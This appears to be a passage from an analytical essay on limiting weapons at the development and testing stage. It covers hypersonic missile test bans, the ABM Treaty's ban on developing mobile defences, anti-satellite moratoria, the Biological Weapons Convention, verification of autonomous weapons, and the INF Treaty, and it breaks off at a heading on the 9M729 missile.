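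Zhao then raised a harder case, the DF-21D, a Chinese ballistic missile for attacking ships. Its warhead steers itself near the end of its flight, so it differs from a glider only in how far it manoeuvres and where its ballistic path ends. Zhao thought a clear line might be technically impossible, though SALT II had set a five per cent threshold for features that also varied continuously. Negotiators could ban, for example, any flight of more than 500 kilometres within the atmosphere at over five times the speed of sound. A missile might then fly 490 kilometres, and the two sides might argue over measurements as they did over the SS-25, but the longest-range gliders would still be easy to recognise.

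Missile defence was a deeper problem because it gave states a reason to want hypersonic missiles. Zhao argued that Russia and China sought them largely out of fear that American defences might one day stop their ballistic missiles. They also worried about precise conventional weapons that fly below hypersonic speed, which the ban would not cover. Gubrud had already argued that hypersonic missiles were unnecessary for deterrence, because a ballistic missile can release light decoys to confuse a defence, which a glider cannot, and suitable defences could shoot a glider down. Zhao (2015), in *What's Possible*, accepted that defending a single site against gliders might be feasible but thought that defending a wide area would be extremely difficult. Even if Gubrud was right about the engineering, Russia and China evidently did not trust American defences to stay as limited as they were.

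Political will was another obstacle. Zhao compared the American belief in technological solutions to a religion, and doubted that the United States would accept a limit it could not verify to its own satisfaction. It had repeatedly rejected a Russian and Chinese treaty on weapons in space, largely for that reason. According to Gubrud, Nagappa added that many countries would find the ban discriminatory because the United States, China and Russia had already flown prototypes. Gubrud replied that all countries would give up usable weapons, and that the gap in knowledge would narrow as civilian technology spread. He agreed that political will was the main obstacle, and proposed moratoria to build trust before the parties began bargaining for definitions that suited their own programmes.

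Zhao proposed instead to restrict how states used the weapons. They could promise not to aim hypersonic missiles at nuclear forces or command centres, and count them in future agreements on strategic arms. Nagappa wanted states to keep nuclear warheads off them. These pledges would have been easier to accept in 2015 than a test ban, but they are easier to break, because outsiders cannot see where a missile is aimed.

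### What happened next

Russia announced in December 2019 that Avangard, an intercontinental glider with a nuclear warhead, had entered service. China displayed the DF-17, a shorter-range missile with a glider, in October 2019 and began to field it in 2020, according to the Pentagon. Russia fired Kinzhal missiles at Ukraine in 2022. Kinzhal is an air-launched ballistic missile, and specialists still disagree about whether it counts as hypersonic in the strict sense, much as Zhao had predicted. The United States, which had started early, activated its first Dark Eagle battery only in December 2025.

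Gubrud was therefore right that there was still time for a ban in 2015. China took about six years to go from its first reported glider flight to fielding the DF-17, and for most of that period a ban could have stopped the weapon because it still needed tests. His answer to Nagappa has weakened since. A ban on all further tests would now leave Russia and China with hypersonic weapons in service, India with none, and the United States with a few missiles that its own evaluators say they cannot yet judge. The United States and the newcomers would now have the most to lose from a ban on hypersonic missile tests, as the Soviet Union did from a test ban in 1970.

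A late ban would still hold back designs that nobody has flown, and armed forces would slowly lose confidence in missiles they could no longer fire for practice. SALT II offers a more realistic model, because it allowed the types that each side had flown by a certain date and restricted new ones. Such a rule would leave Russia and China ahead in existing weapons, so Washington would probably want to be allowed at least one more type of its own.

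Negotiators may have much less time to limit weapons that do not yet exist than they had in 1970 or 2015. If AI and cheap test vehicles cut flight testing from four years to one, even a government that sees the first flight may not be able to negotiate a ban before testing ends. The Nixon administration took 15 months from its inauguration to present its opening proposal on MIRVs. A quota on flight tests would keep testing slow, but states would have to agree to it before they knew which of them would be ahead.

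## What did the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's ban on development and testing achieve?

While failing to stop MIRVs, American and Soviet negotiators agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 26 May 1972 to ban several kinds of missile defence that neither country had yet built. The treaty is the closest precedent for limiting weapons at the development stage. Its purpose was to keep both countries vulnerable. As De Tar (1988) explains in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, each side's ability to retaliate deterred the other from attacking, and a defence that could limit retaliation would have weakened that deterrent.

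The treaty banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles. Each country could keep two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States finished a site in North Dakota but shut it down in 1976 because its limited protection was not worth the running costs.

### Where the ban began

Both countries could still develop fixed, land-based defences and test them at agreed ranges, with up to 15 launchers. Article V set a stricter rule for defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, which neither country could "develop, test, or deploy". Mobile defences worried the negotiators because they could spread quickly beyond the one permitted site, and a weapon in orbit could not be confined to a site at all. A country that had finished testing such a weapon could have built hundreds before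 its rival added enough missiles to overwhelm them. By banning development and testing as well as deployment, the negotiators tried to ensure that building a banned defence would take years of visible activity.

Neither government wanted to give up research, so the ban began after that stage. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began when a prototype or "breadboard model" (a rough assembly that shows whether the parts work together) left the laboratory for field testing. He said that national technical means would have had trouble monitoring the earlier stages. Soviet negotiators accepted this definition of development during the talks, but the two sides never wrote it into the treaty.

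The negotiators also covered weapons that did not yet exist, such as lasers powerful enough to destroy a warhead, in Agreed Statement D, an interpretation attached to the treaty. Neither country could deploy a defence "based on other physical principles", with parts that could substitute for interceptors, launchers or radars, until both had agreed on limits and amended the treaty. A device that only assisted a radar or an interceptor, known as an adjunct, remained legal, as the Department of State (1972) told President Nixon. The United States had a secret programme on land-based lasers at the time, and Nixon had told his negotiators to keep tests of those lasers legal while banning tests of every mobile defence.

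A country might also have turned an air-defence missile into a missile defence by improving it and testing it against a faster target. Article VI therefore banned testing other weapons "in an ABM mode", but the treaty did not define the phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), the United States announced in 1972 that, in its view, such tests would include firing an interceptor at a target that flew like a strategic missile, flying one alongside an ABM test, and flying one higher than defence against aircraft would require. The two countries agreed on a definition in 1978 but kept it secret. The rule had some effect. When the United States complained that the Soviet Union was operating an air-defence radar during missile tests, the Soviet Union soon stopped doing so, though similar disputes led to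 another agreement in 1985.

### The fight over new technologies

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on new physical concepts. Congress and America's allies protested. On 14 October Secretary of State George Shultz called the new reading "fully justified" but said SDI would keep to the earlier, stricter one.

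The two readings differed less than the dispute over them suggested. *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) traces the dispute to a single set of obligations, shown in the last row below.

| Type of defence | Laboratory research | Field tests | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on land, 1972 technology | Allowed | Allowed at agreed ranges | One site |
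| Fixed on land, new technology | Allowed | Allowed at agreed ranges | Banned unless both sides amend the treaty |
| Mobile or in space, 1972 technology | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Mobile or in space, new technology | Allowed | Narrow reading: banned. Broad reading: allowed | Banned |

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, based the broad reading on Article II, which defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer treated that list as part of the definition, so in his view Article V did not cover lasers. *Weighing the Evidence* (1987), a Heritage Foundation paper, added that Agreed Statement D would have been unnecessary if the treaty's articles already covered new technology. The statement restricts only deployment, and the paper pointed out that the drafters mentioned development and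 testing elsewhere when they meant to ban them.

Supporters of the narrow reading replied that the word "currently" has no purpose unless an ABM system could later consist of something else. Agreed Statement D also refers to future devices as "ABM systems", so the term cannot cover only the technology of 1972. The statement still had a use under the narrow reading, because it made explicit that neither side could deploy fixed lasers, although both could test them.

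John Rhinelander, the American delegation's former legal adviser, doubted that Moscow would have accepted the broad reading of the treaty. In 1972, as Irish (1986) recounts in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, the Soviet Union's strength was mass-producing existing defences, while the American strength was new technology. The broad reading would mean that Soviet leaders had permanently given up testing mobile defences based on existing technology but left the Americans free to test ones based on new technology.

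Irish, who had no access to the secret negotiating record, found the text ambiguous but thought an unbiased reader would probably favour the narrow version. The parts of the record that the government later released made the case for that version considerably stronger. In September 1971 an American negotiator had asked his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, whether the draft of Article V covered "any type of present or future components", and Karpov had agreed that it did. Sofaer suggested that Karpov meant only better radars and faster interceptors, but nothing in the record supports this.

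Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, reviewed the classified documents himself. In March 1987 he told the Senate that the ratification hearings, the two countries' later conduct and the negotiating record all supported the narrow reading. Senators also had their own powers to protect, because the Senate's consent would mean little if a president could discard what officials had told it about a treaty. The Soviet Union had protested loudly, but American tests stayed within the treaty because Congress then refused to fund any that went beyond the narrow reading. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally accepted that reading.

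### Testing the parts

SDI engineers kept within the narrow reading by testing parts of weapons, or weapons they had deliberately weakened. In the Delta 180 experiment of September 1986, one satellite rammed another that was firing its rocket to imitate a rising missile. The interceptor moved at about three kilometres a second, slower than the five to ten planned for a real weapon. It found its target only because the target broadcast its position and carried a large radar reflector.

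The Airborne Optical Adjunct was a Boeing 767 with an infrared telescope that could follow warheads. The Pentagon argued that the aircraft was an adjunct, not a banned component, because the telescope's narrow field of view kept it from replacing a radar. For "brilliant pebbles", small interceptors meant to wait in orbit, engineers planned to launch the sensors and steering rockets from the ground. The Pentagon did not count this device as space-based because it would meet its target while falling back to Earth, without entering orbit.

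Soviet satellites and radars could observe many of these flights, but they could not easily confirm that the equipment being tested was weak enough to make the flights legal. A telescope built with a narrow view looks much like one that engineers have partly covered and could uncover in an afternoon. Brent Scowcroft, who became national security adviser in 1989, suggested the simpler standard that American officials should ask before each test whether they would object if the Soviet Union did the same.

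The narrow reading of the treaty stopped engineers from testing a complete mobile system. *Weighing the Evidence* lists tests that SDI had to forgo, including interceptions from orbit and joint tests of airborne or orbiting sensors with interceptors. It argues that only such tests can show whether the separate elements work together. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, which introduces a study by Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, complains that the narrow reading would turn SDI into endless research and eventually end it. Though meant as criticism, this describes fairly well what a development-stage limit is for.

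### A line in kilometres per second

After the Cold War, the treaty's undefined terms made it unclear whether it allowed some defences against shorter-range missiles, known as theatre missile defences. The treaty did not limit these defences, but it forbade giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles. In 1972, the Soviet missiles that counted as strategic included a submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s many theatre missiles flew farther than that, so a defence against them might have counted as an ABM system.

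Range and speed offered a way to draw the line, because a missile must fly faster to go farther. The table gives the lowest launch speed needed for each range, ignoring air resistance and the distance a missile covers while its engines burn.

| Range (km) | Minimum speed (km/s) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | A theatre missile |
| 1,400 | 3.5 | The Soviet submarine missile that counted as strategic in 1972 |
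| 3,500 | 5.2 | China's CSS-2 |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | An intercontinental missile |

The United States proposed that an interceptor should count as an ABM weapon only if it had demonstrated that it could hit a target travelling faster than five kilometres a second. This would have allowed the United States to test its defences against missiles like the CSS-2, which the Congressional Research Service puts at about that speed. Russia wanted to limit both the target and the interceptor to three kilometres a second. It also rejected demonstrated ability as the standard, because it thought an American interceptor might be able to stop Russian missiles without ever having flown against one.

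The agreements signed in September 1997 were a compromise. They exempted interceptors no faster than three kilometres a second from the treaty's limits if their targets flew no faster than five kilometres a second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors were subject to the same target limits, and neither side could base them in space, but each government would judge for itself whether they complied. These terms suited existing American plans. The Army's main theatre interceptor, THAAD, flew at about 2.8 kilometres a second, while the designs the Navy was considering flew at more than four and would have broken Russia's proposed limit.

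A target's speed and range, which radars can measure, are much easier to establish than a telescope's capabilities, so the 1997 rules were an improvement on "in an ABM mode". But the rules were based on how a defence had performed in tests, and Russia worried that it could do more than the tests had shown. Better simulation would make that worry more reasonable. The rules never took effect because President Clinton did not submit them to the Senate.

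### The withdrawal

By then many in Congress wanted to end the treaty rather than refine it. In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 for deploying a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed, according to NTI. The Clinton administration proposed amendments that would have permitted 100 interceptors in Alaska, but Russia refused. In September 2000, after two failed interception tests that year, Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor, saying he lacked enough confidence in the technology.

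President George W. Bush was determined to build the missile defence. In July 2001, according to NTI, a Pentagon review group warned that three plans could soon breach the treaty: building a test site in Alaska, using ships' radars to track long-range targets, and using ABM and other radars together in an interception test. On 25 October, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced that he had postponed radar tests of this kind. In the postponed tests, a ship's radar would have tracked a missile-defence target and, separately, a rocket carrying a satellite, and a radar in California would also have tracked a target.

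The postponements are weak evidence that the treaty was holding the programme back, though Rumsfeld presented them as proof. The October plans would only have had radars track flights that other radars were already tracking. Philip Coyle, who had directed the Pentagon's test office until that January, argued that the programme still had years of permitted testing to do. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

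### What the treaty delayed

The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 and could then test defences that the treaty had banned, so the years since are a rough experiment on the ban's effect. US progress in those years differed greatly from one kind of defence to another.

| Defence | Under the treaty | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interceptors in Alaska | Tests allowed at agreed ranges, deployment banned | First interceptor in its silo in July 2004 |
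| Ship-based interceptors against intercontinental missiles | Tests banned | First successful test in November 2020 |
| Airborne laser against strategic missiles | Tests banned | Destroyed a short-range missile in February 2010, cancelled in 2011 |
| Interceptors in orbit | Tests banned | First prototype contracts in late 2025 |

The defence that engineers had been free to test entered service just over two years after the treaty ended, while the mobile defences, which they had not been free to test, took far longer or never entered service. The negotiators of 1972 had hoped for this, since a ban that starts at field testing should leave a country far from fielding a weapon when it withdraws. But the mobile defences were also harder to build. The ship-based interceptor needed a larger rocket, which the United States and Japan developed mainly to stop shorter-range missiles. Robert Gates,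 defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, judged that the airborne laser would have to be 20 to 30 times as powerful to be useful in war.

The Alaskan interceptors also weaken the premise that armed forces wait for tests before fielding a weapon. The first interceptors were already in place when two successive tests failed, in December 2004 and February 2005, because the interceptors did not leave their silos. The deployed model did not hit a target until September 2006, and no interceptor in the programme was tested against a target of intercontinental range until 2017. The Pentagon fielded the system while still testing it because Bush had wanted a defence in place quickly.

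During the treaty's lifetime, its ban on field tests probably held back few American systems that were ready for flight testing. For the first decade, the United States showed little interest in mobile defences. Irish reports that when McFarlane announced the broad reading in 1985, no SDI project was due to leave the research stage until the early 1990s. He suspects that the Pentagon mainly wanted to stop Reagan from reaffirming the narrow reading at a summit that November. The treaty permitted all three flight tests of brilliant pebbles between 1990 and 1992, but none fully succeeded. The Clinton administration ended that programme in 1993, after the Soviet threat that had justified it was gone.

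The treaty would also have discouraged some projects from ever starting, a delay that a list of postponed tests would not show and that nobody can measure. Managers who expect a ban to last do not ask for money to break it, and firms do not hire engineers for a weapon they can't test. The Congressional Research Service reports that some in Congress feared the Pentagon would hold back even permitted theatre defences to avoid arguments with Russia.

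The treaty did more to give each side warning if the other began building a nationwide defence. In 1988 the SDI office estimated that if the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty at once, it would still need until after 2000 to build such a defence with thousands of interceptors. The office had an incentive to stress the Soviet threat, so its estimate is good evidence that a Soviet breakout would have been slow. Much of the delay would have come from the limits on deployment, because a nationwide defence also needed large radars and factories that the Soviet Union did not have.

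Space-based interceptors are the best case for the view that cost mattered more than law. An interceptor in orbit has to reach a missile while the missile's engines are burning, which lasts only a few minutes. If two of those minutes remain after the decision to fire, and the interceptor averages six kilometres a second, it can reach a missile up to 720 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers about one three-hundredth of the Earth's surface, so a country would need roughly 300 interceptors, spread evenly around the globe, to keep one within range of any given launch site. Stopping ten missiles launched together from the same place would take ten times as many.

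For two decades after 2002, no treaty banned space-based interceptors, yet the United States did not build them. It returned to the idea when rockets became cheaper. In May 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to stop one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. Lower launch prices had cut its earlier estimates by 30 to 40 per cent. President Trump had ordered the development of space-based interceptors that January, as part of the defence he later named Golden Dome. In July Congress provided $5.6 billion for interceptors in space and other weapons that strike missiles soon after launch. The Space Force awarded its first prototype contracts in November 2025, and several companies were working on designs in 2026. Lockheed Martin has said that it aims to test an interceptor in orbit by 2028, a test that Article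 V of the treaty would have forbidden.

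## Which weapons can be developed without a test that outsiders can see?

Lockheed Martin could not hide a test in orbit from other countries' radars and telescopes. Engineers can develop some other weapons through work that a foreign government would not notice, or would not recognise as weapons development. The table ranks six kinds of weapon roughly from the most visible tests to the least.

| Weapon | What outsiders can observe in a test | Civilian activity that resembles it |
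|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive | A shock through the ground, sometimes radioactive gas | Mining blasts, at small yields |
| Long-range missile | Hot exhaust and a long flight | Space launches |
| Anti-satellite missile that destroys its target | A launch, then a satellite breaking into pieces that radars can track | Space launches, though not the break-up |
| Armed drone or autonomous weapon | A drone in flight, but not what its software decides | Survey, farm and delivery drones |
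| Cyber weapon | Usually nothing until someone uses it | Security firms testing their clients' networks |
| Biological weapon | Usually nothing that differs from medical research | Vaccine and drug development |

Outsiders can see almost nothing of how cyber weapons are tested, so a limit on testing them would be very hard to enforce. Bugos (2023), in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, points out that even a defender who catches an intruder in a computer system learns little about the intruder's aims. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the Stuxnet worm at its own nuclear site, on centrifuges like Iran's. Outsiders had discovered the worm only in 2010, when it was already spreading.

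### Anti-satellite missiles

Outsiders can easily detect an anti-satellite test because the wreckage stays in orbit. On 13 September 1985, an American F-15 fighter launched a missile that destroyed Solwind, an ageing scientific satellite, and left more than 250 pieces large enough to track. The Soviet Union had declared a moratorium on anti-satellite launches two years earlier. Congress had already put conditions on the American tests, and in December 1985 it banned further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from them. The Air Force cancelled the missile in 1988.

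Rising costs contributed to that decision, but the ban had also kept the Air Force from testing the weapon properly. The Air Force could still test parts of the weapon without breaking the law, and in 1986 it tested the sensor by flying the missile twice more and aiming it at the infrared light of stars.

Missile defence later provided a much better substitute. In February 2008 an American warship destroyed USA-193, a failed spy satellite, at an altitude of about 250 kilometres. The government said it was protecting people on the ground from the satellite's toxic fuel. The ship used an SM-3, an interceptor the Navy had developed and tested against missiles. Engineers needed only weeks to adapt the software, so the United States had an anti-satellite weapon without a programme to build one.

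An interceptor's speed limits which satellites it can reach. Ignoring air resistance, one that burns out at 3 kilometres a second can climb about 490 kilometres straight up, which is enough to reach only the lowest satellites. One that burns out at 4.5 kilometres a second can climb about 1,230 kilometres and reach most of the satellites that photograph the ground. A state that tests fast interceptors against missiles therefore learns much of what it needs to attack satellites. States may also disagree about the purpose of a test that outsiders can see. In July 2014, China launched an interceptor that destroyed no satellite. China called the flight a missile-defence test, while the United States called it an anti-satellite test.

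Debris was the main reason for the present moratorium. China destroyed a weather satellite in 2007, leaving more than 3,000 trackable pieces, and a Russian test in November 2021 added about 1,500. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight from the Earth to their target. Nearly 40 governments had made the same pledge by 2024, including every member of the European Union. Russia, China and India, the other three countries that have destroyed satellites, had not.

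In a November 2024 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Simon Cleobury wrote that no country opposed the American pledge in principle, though some did not want to support an American initiative. The voting record suggests stronger opposition. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution urging all states to make the pledge, with Russia and China among the nine opposed. They prefer a treaty on weapons in space, and they could fairly object that the United States gave up little, because it can still test the SM-3 against missiles.

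Cleobury also notes that a forbidden test would be obvious but secret preparations for one would not. No treaty has followed the pledge, and any later president can drop it without a vote in Congress. The pledge doesn't cover test flights meant to miss their targets or weapons that attack from orbit, so it is better described as a limit on debris than as a limit on anti-satellite weapons.

### A development ban without inspectors

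The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, as well as producing or stockpiling, biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Members may still work on vaccines and other defences. The treaty has no inspection system. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

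The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then violated it on a vast scale. Around the time it ratified the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that hid military work behind civilian drug research and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States accused the Soviet government of a violation, the Soviets blamed tainted meat, and Western scientists argued for years about who was right. The best evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

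A ban on development therefore covered far more than a test limit would have, but other governments could not enforce it. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a paper from the Washington research institute CNAS, still counts the ban among the most successful arms agreements, even though some states violated it. That is reasonable if success means that most states have not pursued these weapons, but their restraint would have done little to reassure a country that faced the Soviet programme.

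CNAS suggests that states may need formal verification for weapons that others can develop in secret. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons that governments had been negotiating since 1995. It argued that inspections would miss cheating and expose the secrets of drug companies and its own defence laboratories. A working group is now trying again. Its second-to-last session ended in August 2026 with a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

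### One drone, two kinds of software

An autonomous weapon finds, selects and attacks targets without a human operator taking part in those steps. It can look the same as a weapon that a person controls by radio. The physicist Jürgen Altmann would have preferred to ban all uncrewed armed vehicles, because inspectors could look for bomb bays or attachment points under the wings. But he concedes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon. If remote control stays legal, a permitted drone and a forbidden one differ only in their software. Armed forces would be very unlikely to let foreign inspectors read that software, and even if they did, they could load another version after the inspectors left.

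Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that inspectors have no equivalent measurement for AI. Researchers are learning to interpret the inside of a neural network, but cannot yet do so well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

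Developers of autonomous weapons still need tests. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, accepted that a weapon might need only a software switch to become fully autonomous. But they argued that militarily powerful systems would need extensive trials under full autonomous control, which a state would find difficult to conceal. They wanted a treaty to ban developing and testing these weapons as well as using them.

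American experience with AI pilots supports the first half of this argument. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest in which an AI pilot beat a human pilot 5-0 in simulated dogfights. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA's engineers made 21 test flights with AI software in a modified F-16, including practice combat against another F-16 with a human pilot. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period.

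Outsiders can detect many autonomous weapons tests without being able to identify them, and a limit on testing requires both. A foreign satellite that photographed the Air Force's test flights of an AI-controlled fighter would have shown two fighters practising, which is routine. The Air Force kept safety pilots aboard, so even a close look into the cockpit would not have settled whether a person or software was flying. Outsiders might notice a trial of several hundred drones in a swarm, but civilian light shows also fly that many.

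### Combat as the test

In Ukraine, armies have moved much of their testing to the front. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have fitted drones with software that can finish an attack without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, each hit takes one or two drones instead of six or seven. No army at war would wait for a formal test programme to end before using an improvement of that size.

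In most of these drones, a person still chooses the target and the software follows it over the last few hundred metres. But in June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets itself, using a computer built around a commercial Nvidia processor. Ukraine learned this by taking apart drones that Russia was already using. In 2024 Altmann thought a preventive ban was still possible because weapons that search an area for targets did not yet exist, except perhaps for a few early models. He warned that this opportunity might close within a few years, and it is closing if the Ukrainian description is right.

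Countries at peace can also use the war in Ukraine to improve autonomous weapons without flying them at home. In July 2025 Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence companies, invited foreign firms to send weapons to be tested at the front. The firms train Ukrainian soldiers online to use them, and the soldiers report how the weapons performed. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that allies would be able to train AI models on Ukrainian combat data.

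A limit that starts at the first field test depends on that test coming before fielding and warning other states. But soldiers often receive these drones before such a test, and engineers then improve them through software updates. Other governments may learn what a drone can do only after it has attacked someone. The evidence from Ukraine is strongest for small, cheap drones, whose makers can afford to lose many while they learn. A state would have more reason to test an autonomous bomber or submarine thoroughly before fielding it, and other states could see the vehicle even if they couldn't see its software.

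### What the Geneva drafts ask for

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to hold further talks to develop rules within two years, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but others, including the United States, Russia and Israel, were opposed. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

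The main proposals on autonomous weapons do not limit testing, and some ask for more of it. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, asks states to conduct "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations" before they deploy an autonomous weapon. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots, calls for that text to become part of a binding agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly.

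These proposals come from humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants. Testing helps show whether a weapon can do so. A test limit has nearly the opposite purpose, which is to keep a weapon from becoming good enough to use. Negotiators who wanted to serve both purposes would have to separate tests that make a weapon safer for civilians from tests that make it more effective, but for targeting software these are often the same tests.

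The December draft did cover the stages before deployment. It told states not to manufacture or stockpile autonomous weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law, and to take the rules into account in design and development. The experts adopted a weaker text in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability and reliability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes.

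In a session that the United Nations transcribed, the chair explained that the text describes an autonomous weapon by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone with a hidden autonomous mode would therefore count as one, but nobody could confirm the mode without access to the software. In the same session, Türkiye said that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research and development or require states to share source code or training data. A week later, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. A test limit would be a preventive restriction, and Russia could block it alone under the consensus rule.

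### Checking afterwards who chose the target

Since nobody can verify in advance that a drone lacks an autonomous mode, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking after each attack that a person had ordered it. The operator's console would record what the operator saw and did, including a video of the operator's hands on the controls. A computer would reduce this record to a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. The state would keep the record, and a sealed "glass box" would store the hash and the time. Everyone could examine the box's hardware and software.

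The console would send the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, and that box would also log the time of firing. If the order came before the shot and both boxes held the same hash, the weapon must have been in contact with that console. An international organisation would collect the hashes regularly. Months later, when the record no longer had military value, the organisation could ask for the original record, recalculate its hash and check that it matched the one collected earlier.

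Investigators could choose attacks at random or follow up suspicious ones. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person and for swarms that would need an unrealistic number of operators. For instance, if 200 drones picked separate targets within ten seconds and the attacking unit had 20 operators, each operator would have had to approve an attack every second.

The scheme protects secrets well because a hash reveals nothing about the record behind it. It is less suited to the drones now used in much of the fighting in Ukraine. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, which is true for a large drone that costs millions of dollars but may not be for one that costs $500 and flies once. A drone that destroys itself would also have to send its data to the console just before impact. But Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains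 that armies want autonomy partly because it works where the signal is lost. A jammed drone could not send the data, so an honest army would often be unable to prove that a person had chosen the target.

A matching hash shows only that nobody changed the record later, not that the operator thought about the target before approving it or that the army registered all its drones. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating and develop rules for weapons that destroy themselves. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells, which have to react faster than people can, but a state could use those defences to practise some of the same autonomous functions.

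Even a perfect version would verify how states use weapons, not how they develop them, so in peacetime there would be no attacks to check. A state could finish developing its autonomous software in simulation and on ordinary drones, leave it switched off, and install it across its whole fleet when a war began.

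## What do limits on fielding add, and how quickly could a state abandon them?

Test limits also leave a gap for larger weapons, similar to the one that drone software exposes. A state can have finished designs ready when a test limit ends, as the American Joint Chiefs warned in 1954, and AI would let it finish more of them. A limit on fielding narrows this gap by also restricting production, deployment and training, which take time and are easier for outsiders to see.

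### Designs in reserve

The hypothetical weapon described earlier needs four years of design and then 20 tests at five a year. When a test ban ends, a state with a finished design can have a tested weapon four years before a state that starts from nothing. If AI cuts design to seven months, that lead shrinks to seven months. AI therefore lets a state store more designs, but each gives it a shorter head start. AI also helps a state surprised by a rival's breakout, provided its own AI is about as good as the rival's.

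A large reserve of designs still gives its owner more choice. During a 12-year ban, a team that needs four years for each design finishes three, while the same team working seven times faster finishes 21. Testing all 21 would take 420 tests, or 84 years at five a year, but the team could start with whichever design looked most useful against the weapons its rival had fielded in the meantime.

A state might also decide that its simulations are good enough and skip the tests. *Tried and tested*, a European Leadership Network paper by Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues (2025), warns that AI could encourage this belief among states seeking nuclear weapons. A limit on fielding would still apply to such a state.

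### A ban on testing, building and owning

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned the flight testing, production and possession of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The treaty text, published by the Reagan Library (1987), required both countries to stop producing and flight-testing these missiles as soon as the treaty entered into force, and to destroy the last of them within three years. They destroyed 2,692, according to the Arms Control Association (2019).

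The treaty also covered missiles that had been tested but never deployed. Each country had one, the American Pershing IB and the Soviet RK-55, and had to destroy it within six months. A ban on deployment alone would have let both countries keep these missiles in storage. To prevent engineers from learning from the destruction, an inspector had to confirm that each missile stage carried no data-collecting instruments before a crew burned it.

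The INF Treaty let engineers keep their drawings and let both countries put similar missiles on ships and aircraft. Engineers often want to test a naval cruise missile from land first, so the treaty allowed this at a test site, from a fixed launcher used only for tests and visibly different from the launchers of ground-based missiles. The United States says Russia used this exception to develop a forbidden missile, the 9M729.

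### The 9M729

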